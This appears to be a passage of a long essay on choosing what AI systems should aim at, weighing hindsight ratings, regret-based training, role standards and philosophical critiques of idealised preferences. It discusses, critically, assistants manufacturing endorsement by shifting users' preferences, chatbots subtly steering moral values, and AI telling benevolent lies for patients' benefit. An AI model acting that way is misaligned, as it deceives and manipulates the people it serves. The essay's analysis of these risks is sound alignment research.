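Trust fell most clearly. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32 of them, and the average change was −0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). They changed their relevance ratings more often, in 54 cases, but a third of those changes were upwards. All 29 changes to clarity ratings were downwards, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), presumably because so few people gave ratings.

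The result for trust is also weak, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating, and five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when nothing has changed. They call their findings exploratory and say they can't tell whether the second ratings reflect better judgement, altered expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one should have seen the outcome coming. They did not objectively measure how any task turned out.

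People may also answer differently the second time for no particular reason. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a study that asked people the same questions about which patient should receive a scarce kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. The paper warns that unstable answers could mislead developers of AI tools trained on them. BITE had no comparison group that gave second ratings after the same delay without a related event. Such a group would help separate the effect of learning the outcome from the effect of being asked twice.

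The interviews show more clearly what hindsight can add. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues. One of them replied that the policy no longer existed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Another participant found a recipe confusing once she was cooking from it, and the meal was smaller than she expected. An immediate rating could not have included either discovery. In the first case, though, a rater who already knew what the colleague knew could have spotted the mistake straight away.

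### Training on regret

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, developers would ask volunteers such things as whether they regret a decision, see their situation more clearly or have made progress towards their goals. Developers would first use the answers to test systems, then train on them once they had shown that the answers measure something real.

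Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply on any one evening. But repeated for weeks, it can stop the user from facing the facts, and a rater who sees only one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

Such a system has to learn which of many replies led to the eventual regret. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from cheap to expensive:

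- Raters score single replies for features that psychologists connect with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or supporting her without endorsing her view. Researchers would still have to show that these features predict the outcomes people care about.
- A model learns to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part. If a reply raises the predicted chance of no regret from 50% to 60%, it earns 0.1.
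- Developers compare whole conversations by what users said weeks later. This avoids judging single replies but requires many people to respond to follow-ups.

The second kind uses potential-based shaping. Ignoring discounting, the rewards for single replies add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the system can't collect extra reward by making the prediction go up and down. Anderson and colleagues note that this helps spread credit across replies but does not settle which outcome should count.

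Regret is an imperfect choice for that outcome. If home dialysis goes badly for 10 patients in 100 and clinic dialysis for 20, some of those 10 will regret following advice that was sound when they got it. Averaging over many patients would still show that home dialysis is the better choice, but regret in any single conversation may reflect only bad luck. Averaging is harder to rely on when people don't regret bad advice. The dishwasher customer had no regrets because he never learned about the cheaper model, and other customers whom the chatbot treats the same way will have none either.

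Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term follow-up is noisy and risks users' privacy, and they want it to be optional and to collect little data. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which affect people in the long run without anyone checking how. Critics might object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant obeys them, thinks with them or challenges them, and let them overrule it. They admit that this does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels steer people too. Volunteers who still answer questions weeks later may also differ from people who have stopped using the system, some of whom may have stopped because of its advice.

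### Judging by the preferences a person ends up with

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that could cover a much longer period, which it calls reflective endorsement. It treats a person's preferences as something that changes along with the world and with what the AI does. An AI's behaviour passes if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. D measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, and is high if she would then judge that some readily available change would have been better. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow.

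A patient's verdict on her treatment depends on when she looks back. A month into home dialysis, she may be struggling with the training and wish she had chosen the clinic, but after two years she may be glad she didn't. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its measure depends on the chosen end date and mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement throughout a period. It also leaves open how to find out how dissatisfied she is.

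A more serious problem is that the AI may have shaped the preferences by which she judges it. Suppose an assistant mentions the friendly company at the clinic every evening and rarely mentions free afternoons at home. After a year, the patient values company above independence and sincerely endorses her choice of the clinic, and D is 0. But if the assistant had praised independence, she might have endorsed home treatment just as sincerely. Her approval is then manufactured endorsement, meaning that the AI obtained it by changing her until she approved of what it did. Hindsight simulation would not reveal this because it assumes that her preferences stay the same.

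Chatbots may be able to change people's values in much less than a year, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). The study's chatbot was instructed to ask people why they had rated an event as they did, offer a few considerations in a predetermined direction and suggest a minor adjustment, without openly telling them to raise or lower the rating. People could easily feel that they were reflecting for themselves. The moral graph relies on a chatbot that asks about reasons in a similar way. Klingefjord and colleagues meant theirs to draw out people's own values, but their participants' report that the process had clarified what mattered to them would not by itself rule out steering.

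*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds other limits, two of which are directly relevant to manufactured endorsement. One, epistemic integrity, forbids the AI to increase, on average, the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out telling the patient that nobody trains people for home dialysis, though it might still allow a year of true but one-sided remarks.

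Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as a minimal version of the assistant. Suppose the patient's weight on independence would have stayed at 0.6 for three years under the baseline, but with the assistant it falls to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in successive years. The gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6. The assistant would therefore exceed a limit of 0.15 on the gap at any one time, or of 0.5 on the total, however happy the patient was.

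These limits depend heavily on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, where changing people is part of the purpose. It also accepts that not intervening is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The formula can also miss influence because it compares average preferences. If the assistant had an even chance of pushing the patient's weight on independence to 0.3 or to 0.9, the average would still be 0.6, so the formula would show no influence.

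Carroll and colleagues, whose work *Constructive Alignment* summarises, consider a stricter rule that avoids choosing between the patient's earlier and later preferences. It accepts an AI's behaviour only if that behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in question. The assistant that persuades the patient to favour the clinic would fail, because her original preferences rank its behaviour below doing nothing. But much useful advice would fail too, while doing nothing always passes. A patient who has to choose a treatment this month would get no help from the assistant, and leaflets, relatives and advertisements would shape her preferences instead.

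## The case against defining the aim by idealised preferences

Full information, longer reflection and hindsight all put people in a better position to judge. A developer who treats their judgements as evidence of what is good has an obvious reason to want these conditions, because they reduce mistakes. It is harder to see why someone would want them if they think the judgement itself makes an outcome good. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that philosophers who define a person's good by her idealised desires mostly have no good reason for idealising them.

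### Improving a watch

People have good reason to keep a watch's battery charged and its mechanism clean, since a well-kept watch is more likely to show the right time. Enoch asks what would follow if the watch's reading determined the time. A neglected watch would then be as accurate as a well-kept one because, as Sobel quotes him, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

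Applied to the defining use of idealised preferences, the argument runs as follows:

1. We normally improve the conditions for judging because this helps people track a fact that does not depend on their judgement.
2. On the defining use, there is no such fact about what is good for a person, because her idealised preferences are what make things good for her.
3. So the defining use cannot justify the improvement in the normal way.
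4. Every other justification on offer either assumes an independent fact after all or picks the conditions to produce answers that people already wanted.
5. So the defining use has no good justification for idealising preferences.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Enoch supports by going through the justifications he finds in the literature. One is that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that any number of theories could be built to give the same answers, so a theory needs further support. The philosopher David Lewis appeals instead to ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully and trust our desires more afterwards. Enoch answers that we do this because we implicitly believe that value is already there and that imagination helps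 us to see it.

He makes an exception for people who want to revise our ideas about value. They can say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and that idealised desires are the best replacement for it. This is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their accounts roughly as revisions of this kind. A developer could likewise say that he is choosing an aim for an AI system, whatever "good for the patient" means in ordinary speech. But the developer would still need an argument, beyond the definition itself, that this is a sensible aim to choose.

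Enoch also thinks that people who ground value in desire have a natural reason to count the desires we actually have. Railton wanted a person's good to have some appeal for her, and Enoch points out that this concerns the actual person, not her fully informed adviser. Yet an account that counts every actual desire gives clearly wrong answers, as with the woman who wants to marry her unsuitable sweetheart. Enoch thinks that counting idealised desires instead gives better answers but lacks a rationale.

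### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel replies that idealisation does track a fact about what an option would be like. Since this is not a fact about value, tracking it does not assume that there is already a right answer about what is good for someone. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The rater who rejects home dialysis because she imagines a patient alone with a machine and a manual is rejecting an arrangement nobody has proposed. Once she knows about the training and the help, her preference is about home dialysis as it really is.

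If this is right, premise 4 is false. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose full information as the condition, since critics constantly complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

He also denies that actual desires should be favoured by default over better-informed ones. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has no reason to feel alienated from it, and visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes which restaurants are good without worrying that the answer will give them alien desires. People are often more alienated from some of their actual desires, such as unwanted cravings, than from the desires they would have if they knew more.

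Enoch then answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks the central idea of these theories does call for idealised attitudes, but not in the way most of their supporters suppose.

Sobel's reply seems to defeat the claim that *no* idealisation has a rationale, but it justifies much less than most of the proposals for AI systems require. It supports giving people more information, and more experience insofar as that shows them what an option is like. It does not obviously support changing the people themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, would also remove Fred's hatred of Steve. Losing the hatred might change what Fred cares about without making him see Steve any more accurately, so the case for removing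 it has to rest on Fred's actual wish to be rid of it.

Accurate information can change a desire without making it a better response to the thing it is about. Suppose a rater studies close-up photographs of needles going into arms and becomes disgusted by every kind of dialysis. The photographs are accurate, but her disgust may be a reaction to the pictures more than to the treatment. Sobel's test is whether complete and accurate information would create or sustain the desire, and this does not distinguish the two reactions. He also accepts that the rationale for idealising is weaker to the extent that an idealisation falls short of a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like.

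The philosopher Donald Hubin offers a simpler way to handle many of the same mistakes. He would count only what people actually want for its own sake and use facts to find out how to get it. If the rater wants the patient to be safe and free, she can learn from the facts about training that home treatment is safer than she thought, and nobody needs to ask what an imaginary version of her would want. This works less well when the facts might give her a new concern, such as the company of fellow patients. Enoch is not satisfied with Hubin's view either, because Hubin has to explain why only some actual desires count.

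### Where there is something to track

These objections don't apply to a developer who uses idealised judgements as evidence. Such a developer wants rested and informed raters because their judgements are more likely to be accurate. In the television experiments by Liang and colleagues, whether the set met the customer's requirement did not depend on anyone's rating, so a hindsight rating could be right or wrong about it.

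Someone who uses idealised preferences only as evidence can also choose between ways of improving raters' judgement by comparing their results. If raters who have read a leaflet predict patients' outcomes more accurately than raters who have thought for a month without one, they should rely on the leaflet. This test isn't available to someone who defines the aim by idealised preferences.

But he then has to say what the judgements are evidence *of*. "How the patient's life goes" is vague, and philosophers turned to full-information accounts partly to avoid listing what makes a life go well. Several recent proposals for AI try to specify an aim differently.

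### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should meet the normative standards for its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job should follow the standards for that job.

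Several of the reasons concern what preferences leave out. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, but we can learn little about those from the preference alone. If a patient picks the clinic over home because she does not want to burden her husband, a single score for the clinic omits that reason. Her values may also have no common scale, in which case a single utility function would impose an overall ranking of home and clinic that she does not hold. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help either, because it provides a test of whether preferences are coherent but no way to judge which ones are acceptable.

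Preferences also change with time and context. An assistant that serves the patient for ten years will find that she wants different things before treatment, after a bad session and once she has adapted, so it is unclear what matching "her preferences" would mean. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that learning a reward from comparisons can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to judge every outcome on a single scale. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip is plausibly such a task, but advising someone on how to live with kidney failure is not.

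Another problem with idealised preferences is that we can't tell from people's choices how much of them is due to bias. Favouring simpler explanations does not solve this, or even rule out the absurd explanation that people consistently try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

The case for negotiated standards is that people can agree on how a system should behave without agreeing on what is good. Two patients who would make different choices about dialysis might both want an assistant that tells them the truth about it. But when raters compare two answers, they give one overall preference, which doesn't separate whether an answer meets a standard from everything else they like about it.

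For a medical assistant in the dialysis case, patients, relatives, kidney nurses, doctors and the health service might agree on something like this:

- The assistant describes what each treatment involves, including the training for home treatment and the tiredness that many clinic patients report after sessions.
- It asks about the patient's home, work and support before leaning either way.
- It separates questions that medical facts can settle from those that depend on what she cares about.
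- It mentions how much work a relative would have to do, because the relative has a stake in the choice too.
- It refers her to her kidney team for anything that depends on her medical records.

Answers A and B both fall short of this standard because neither asks the patient anything first. The rater now checks whether the answer explains the training and asks about the patient's circumstances, so her own fear of a machine in the bedroom affects the result less. She may not know that the training exists, but an expert can add it to her checklist.

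The standard requires the assistant to find out what this patient wants and help her with it, but does not determine which treatment is better for her. Her preferences still matter, but the reason is that a good medical assistant would listen to them.

### A floor beneath people's wishes

*Position*, the 2026 paper on aligning AI to people's aspirations, warns that if some parties hold values that should have no place in an AI system, negotiation may make those values part of the standard. It cites UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which large majorities in some countries reject gay people. To keep such values out, the paper proposes minimum requirements that no agreement or preference may override.

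The floor works like a constrained optimisation problem. Competence is the objective, which means solving the user's actual problem, and the system pursues it within three constraints:

- Accuracy: what the system tells people has to be true.
- Honesty: the system must not mislead, whether by stating what it represents as false, by leaving things out strategically or by sounding more confident than it is.
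- Lawfulness: it must not help people to bribe officials, fabricate evidence or otherwise escape rules that should apply to everyone. This does not oblige it to carry out every lawful request.

The system may not violate a constraint to better meet its objective. For instance, it can help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it can't invent a customer's testimonial. If no answer satisfies all the constraints, it refuses. In practice, *Position* accepts some compromise over how strictly to enforce honesty, since users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for asking for a sales pitch.

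A system that aims only at good outcomes might learn to lie to people for their own good. If inflated confidence makes patients more likely to stick with their treatment, an outcome-driven assistant could overstate how well home dialysis usually goes. *Position* rules this out however much the patient would benefit. Like an honest clinician, the assistant can choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, but it can't make things up.

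In this respect the floor differs from coherent extrapolated volition, which *Position* describes as "volitional all the way down". An AI that aimed to satisfy people's extrapolated wishes would deceive them if it concluded that, after ideal reflection, they would approve of benevolent deception. A floor of honesty would rule this out. Requiring accuracy and competence departs less from extrapolated volition, which is already defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought better. However, developers can test for accuracy and competence today, while nobody can test the result of the extrapolation.

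Critics may say that the floor is itself a bundle of Western values. *Position* grants that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but replies that each part can be checked against something outside anyone's opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably and impersonally. The reply works best for accuracy. One can measure how impersonally a country applies its rules, but this does not show that impersonality should count for more than loyalty to one's family.

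The surveys are also weaker evidence against idealised preferences as the aim than against actual ones. Some parents who believe in physical punishment might change their minds if they knew what it does to children. Others might not, and the floor would have to exclude their preference. It is not obvious that it could, since many countries permit the practice and a parent can ask about it without asking for anything false.

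Most choices, including the one between home and clinic, lie above the floor. *Position* allows different values when both sides respect accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and no outside benchmark makes one side plainly right.

### Flourishing without an endpoint

A system can meet minimum standards and still do people little good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) compares current safety work to a psychology that studies only mental illness. It calls for AI systems that stay safe and cooperative but also actively support human flourishing. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

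Laukkonen and colleagues draw on four families of theories about what makes a life go well: happiness, the satisfaction of desires (including informed desires and desires about what to desire), a list of goods such as relationships and accomplishment, and the exercise of virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. They treat flourishing as depending on all four and varying between cultures and stages of life.

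Laukkonen and colleagues name coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner but do not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. Their target keeps evolving, with many people and groups pursuing different goals. Developers would supply adaptable models, which communities and users would shape further. Where values are fundamentally opposed, Laukkonen and colleagues admit that designing an AI means making a moral choice, and they would favour values that leave room for liberty and disagreement.

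To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues rely on what they call consented guidance. A user may authorise the assistant to hold her to her higher-order goals, or ask for one that just follows instructions. Suppose a dialysis patient says she wants to become more independent. The assistant might help her prepare for the training and let her do more of the planning herself as her confidence grows. They would count it a success if she both completed a task and gained the skill to do it without help next time. That is easier to observe than what she would want with full information, although skill is only one part of a good life.

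Shaping an assistant to a community can conflict with shaping it to a user. If a patient's community expects families to nurse their sick at home, an assistant tuned to the community will favour home treatment, but the patient may want to go to a clinic to spare her family. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, but do not answer the question.

### The idealisers' reply

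Suppose patients, relatives and clinicians meet to agree on the medical assistant's standard, and most of them share the healthy public's belief that life on dialysis is miserable. They agree that the assistant should play down work and travel when it talks to new patients, so as not to raise false hopes. Everyone affected had a say, but the standard rests on a mistaken belief. The natural remedy is to inform the participants first, let experienced patients speak and give everyone time to think. An idealiser will point out that he proposed the same improvements for raters. And if most of the people affected never take part, and the standard is instead what they *would* agree to, their agreement is as hypothetical as the wishes of Patient-Plus.

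Real people can agree, at least on some scale. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 demographically representative participants to draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules for models where the public disagreed with them, but rejected some proposals as too risky. These exercises show that developers can collect principles from the public, but not that the participants understood what they were endorsing, and OpenAI kept the final say over its rules.

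Enoch could press his version of the problem against role-based standards by asking why, if agreement makes a standard legitimate, an uninformed agreement should count for any less. Defenders of these standards have a good answer, which is that people deserve to know what they are agreeing to. Courts likewise will not hold someone to a contract that she signed because of a fraud. This reason concerns how to treat the participants and does not assume that there is a hidden right answer they might miss. It leaves open how much they need to know, but the requirement is far more modest than full information, because it concerns how an assistant should behave in general and not every life a particular patient might lead. The parties can also meet again after a year and correct what went wrong.

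The reply applies only partly to the floor, since whether a statement about dialysis is true does not depend on who agreed to it. How far it applies depends on why developers should adopt the floor. *Position* gives two justifications. The first appeals to idealised preferences, describing the floor as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". The second is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal. This needs no idealisation and works well for accuracy and competence, but it works less well for an absolute ban on kind lies, because *Position* grants that flattering illusions can keep people motivated and well. Above the floor, competence means serving the user's own goal. If the patient's goal rests on a false belief, the assistant has to correct the belief and then see what she wants, which is a small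 step towards her informed preferences.

*Positive Alignment* avoids the demand for a single answer, since an assistant can let the patient try one treatment and change her mind. But her choice of guidance raises the same question of what she would choose under better conditions. Laukkonen and colleagues say that people routinely misjudge what will make them better off, yet those same people must choose the goals the assistant holds them to. If the patient asks for encouragement to stay with home treatment and then wants to give up after a bad week, the assistant has to follow either the earlier wish or the later one. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, if ever, it may resist what she says she wants now.

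## Whether an idealised rater would have one settled preference

A patient who asks for encouragement on Monday and wants to give up on Sunday has conflicting wishes. Idealising her would help the assistant if, given enough information and time, she would come to want the same thing whichever day she started from. Anyone who defines her good by her idealised preferences needs this convergence to happen in a fairly wide range of cases. Several philosophers have argued that it often wouldn't happen, for reasons that more information can't remove.

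### The same facts in different forms

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected to Brandt's test of repeated exposure to the facts, arguing that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are represented. Four hours of dialysis three times a week takes up about 7% of the week, or 26 whole days a year. A patient who hears "7%" may not mind, while one who hears "26 days" may think of her annual holiday and ask whether she could at least spend that time at home. Neither patient has made a mistake, and the two figures give the same information.

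Brandt asks for vivid representations, but several might be equally vivid. An idealiser could show the patient all of them, though her preference might then depend on which one she saw last. He could also count only the desires that survive every representation. That would give her fewer settled preferences, and she might have none between home and clinic.

Loeb finds a similar problem in deciding which facts to include. If only the science of the patient's own day counts, as Brandt proposed, her good can change whenever scientists publish new findings. If everything counts, she might need several lifetimes to learn it all, and her judgement might keep changing as she learned. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that such limits are not a problem for a sufficiently powerful agent. This deals with the lack of time, but the more powerful the agent, the less obvious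 it is that the patient should care what it wants. Loeb concludes that no single theory can satisfy both intuitions that make full information attractive, one of which is that a person's good must be able to motivate her.

### Comparing lives by living them

Sobel later defended idealised desires against Enoch, but in the 1990s he thought that full-information accounts were unworkable. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, relies on two claims. One is that nobody can judge certain lives without experiencing them. The other is that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If both are true, an adviser who wants to compare a patient's possible lives has three ways to learn about them, and each has a problem:

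- Someone tells her about them. A description may leave out what it is like to live that way, which could be what she most needs to know.
- She lives them one after another. After ten years of free afternoons at home, she can't experience the clinic as a patient would who had never known anything else.
- She lives each one with her memory of the others erased, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, as someone who has lived many, may be very different from living it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad.

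The order in which a person lives two lives can change which one they prefer. Suppose life X scores 8 and life Y scores 7 while being lived, but a remembered life loses a fifth of its score once the person has lived another. Someone who lives X first will then prefer Y, by 7 to 6.4, but they will prefer X, by 8 to 5.6, if they live Y first.

| Order | Final score of X | Final score of Y | Preferred life |
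|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 6.4 | 7 | Y |
| Y, then X | 8 | 5.6 | X |

At the end she has lived the same two lives in both cases and made no error of reasoning, yet she prefers whichever life came last. The order matters because the two lives are close in value compared with how much memory distorts them. She would prefer X in either order if a remembered life lost less than an eighth of its score, which would keep X above 7, or if X scored more than 8.75 to begin with. So an adviser who handles easy choices well may still fail on the hard ones, where people most want advice.

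Dividing 6.4 by 0.8 to bring X back to 8 is right only if the score fell because her memory of X faded. If she instead lowered the score because living life Y made her realise how lonely she had been in life X, the correction would undo something she had learned. The scores would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a rater could make the same choices because she cares a lot about safety or because she overrates it out of fear.

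Erasing her memory between lives works better in this example. If she then remembers both lives and each loses a fifth of its score, X gets 6.4 and Y gets 5.6, whatever the order. But this assumes that all lives fade equally, and an eventful life could plausibly be easier to recall than a quiet one. If X lost 30% and Y only 10%, Y would win by 6.3 to 5.6.

Sobel also objects that the adviser's outlook would change over time, so the patient would have many advisers, one for each moment, and they might disagree. Sobel adds that an adviser who has experienced something close to perfection might see the patient's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the patient would be better off dead. That judgement might reflect the contrast with the adviser's own life more than anything about the patient's.

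### Replies that ask for less

One response to the disagreement is to let the advisers negotiate. In a LessWrong article, crazy88 and a co-author raise Sobel's objections against coherent extrapolated volition and suggest a parliament, borrowing the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of the patient that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these would vote and trade with one another. No version would need its memory erased, because none would have to live several lives.

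Suppose half the parliament's members have lived X and then Y, and the other half Y and then X. A simple vote ends in a tie. If members can trade according to how much they care, X wins, because its supporters prefer it by 2.4 points and Y's supporters prefer Y by only 0.6. The result depends on the parliament's rules, and trading also relies on a point representing the same strength of preference for every member.

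The article accepts that no member will have experienced every life, so members may misjudge the lives they missed. If most of the paths lead to insanity, choosing members at random could also produce "a vote by the mad". The article suggests that these flaws might be fatal if the parliament defined what is good for the patient, but that an AI could still learn a good deal from the parliament about what she values. The objection about being better off dead may apply to the parliament too.

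Others question how much the adviser needs to know. Anton Tupa, whose dissertation Gwern summarises, doubts that knowing what it is like to live a life matters much for evaluating it, and thinks an adviser could rely on the facts about it. Healthy people underestimated how much dialysis patients adapt, but nobody had told them everything about how patients feel, so their mistake doesn't show that facts could never be enough.

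Murphy (1999) takes Sobel to be objecting partly that full information removes limitations that help shape how we value things at all. He suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape the objection, though he prefers a theory based on actual desires. For dialysis, a modest condition might include how long the training lasts, how patients feel after sessions, what people who have tried both treatments say about them, and perhaps a trial month of each, so nobody would have to live a whole life twice. But this leaves more undecided, because two equally well-informed patients, or the same patient on two occasions, could still prefer different treatments. Someone also has to choose how much information to require, which matters most if the resulting preference is supposed to define the patient's good.

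A reader called torekp, commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, argues that an account of someone's good need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't sort every head into "bald" or "not bald". If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. In the toy case, X and Y would be incomparable. But a life Z that scores only 4 first-hand would rank below both in every order, so the patient could still use the account to rule out Z. This is a good answer to the objection that full information is useless if it leaves gaps. But it also means that a reward model, which gives every answer a single number, will misrepresent the patient's good wherever there is a gap.

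### Whether the adviser is still the patient

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) examines the "bird's-eye" standpoint from which a person is supposed to survey all her possible lives. An afternoon at the clinic is welcome company to someone who dreads being alone but an ordeal to someone who dreads small talk, and the patient could become either person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains the difficulty that both Rosati and Sobel see in this standpoint. To decide which way of experiencing the afternoon is best, the adviser would have to have both points of view at once, and having one excludes having the other.

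Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A patient who learns that her fully informed self would want home treatment for her might object that this stranger isn't really her. Rosati has doubts about this objection, because she thinks the fully informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint still addresses the concerns that led the patient to seek it. But becoming fully informed would change the patient greatly, and might give her traits she would reject.

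Shemmer uses an example to distinguish two ways in which information can change someone. A fully informed adviser has a religious conversion, which the facts permit but do not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person has no obvious reason to do so, even if she learns that the adviser wants it. But if the adviser wants her to stop drinking from a glass because it contains bleach, anyone who knew the same facts and wanted to stay alive would agree. Shemmer would require the adviser to be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This requirement excludes the conversion, but he thinks the resulting account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

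He also points out that the adviser needs a standard for turning her own wishes into wishes for someone else. If years of study have taught her to love proving theorems, she shouldn't simply want the same life for a labourer who has never studied mathematics. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for the other person, and that is what the account was supposed to define.

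Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against another of Rosati's complaints, that it ties people to their present motives and so can't help them decide what sort of person to be. He counts a person's ideals among her motives, so if a patient is afraid of needles but wants to be braver, that wish counts too. This makes the adviser less of a stranger, but it doesn't determine how much the wish should count against the fear.

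The philosopher L. A. Paul gives another reason to doubt that better information would settle such questions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. In it, your friends have all become vampires and say they love it, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes, and you can't know what it is like without becoming one. Paul thinks that having a child can be similar. If so, you can't choose in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for you. She suggests choosing instead according to whether you want to discover what the new life and preferences would be like.

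Paul is writing about how to choose, not how to define a person's good, but her argument also raises a problem for the adviser. The adviser can't judge the new life properly before living it, and after living it she judges with different preferences. Starting dialysis is probably a milder case than becoming a vampire. Patients may keep most of their other concerns, so a newcomer should be able to learn a good deal from other patients' reports.

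A person can also come to prefer whichever option she didn't take. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. Her later judgement would count against either choice, whereas in the toy case it would support either one, because the person there is always glad to be living her latest life. So in both cases, waiting to ask her afterwards doesn't help.

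### Choosing between procedures

The objections so far mostly take the procedure as given and concern where it would lead. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone could choose the procedure. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept that idealised preferences define what is valuable for a person, but came to doubt that they could supply a standard with the authority people wanted.

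He compares humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction "maximize paperclips" written in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy vastly more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same instruction. Idealisation is supposed to turn our tangled and often conflicting desires, habits and principles into a consistent set of values, but humans have no such slot to check the result against.

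One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she may think of it as brainwashing. Afterwards, she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. It is not clear whether her idealised self should have read the book. Carlsmith discusses three ways of choosing a procedure that would answer such questions:

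- Choose it without consulting her attitudes. He finds full information the most plausible candidate, but the order in which she learns things might matter, and facts alone don't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Requiring her to be calm or empathetic as well would bring in values that need a justification of their own.
- Use the procedure that she actually favours. She may be torn about this too. She may also favour a bad one, such as a procedure that fixes her present beliefs before she has learned very much. And it is unclear why her opinions about procedures should outrank everything else she cares about.
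- Use the procedure that she would favour after idealisation. This is circular until someone says which idealisation. It doesn't help much to require that the procedure lead her to endorse that same procedure, because a brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If her values are whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years, one can ask why the standard isn't a hundred copies and a billion years. In ordinary life people stop thinking when further thought isn't worth the effort, as Rawls advised. That makes sense for someone looking for an answer, but here the procedure is supposed to be what makes the answer right, and the effort of thinking seems irrelevant to that.

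Carlsmith still thinks that some choices would be mistakes. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, and he thinks this is enough to make eating bricks a mistake for him. Where the versions disagree, he would treat them as advisers and decide for himself which to listen to. He thinks such decisions partly create a person's values, so she can't simply discover what her values are. This means that an AI could describe several idealised versions of the patient to her, but it could not determine which one is really her.

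In the comments, someone who had sketched an idealisation process in 2012, apparently Christiano, agreed that idealised judgement doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defended it as a useful heuristic. People who are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good. They could remove the most obvious of these obstacles, then let their better-placed selves choose the next small improvement, and so on. The commenter expected this to become much less useful after a few steps, once people had dealt with the obvious problems. Even simple steps involve values, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable kind of idealisation to defer to.

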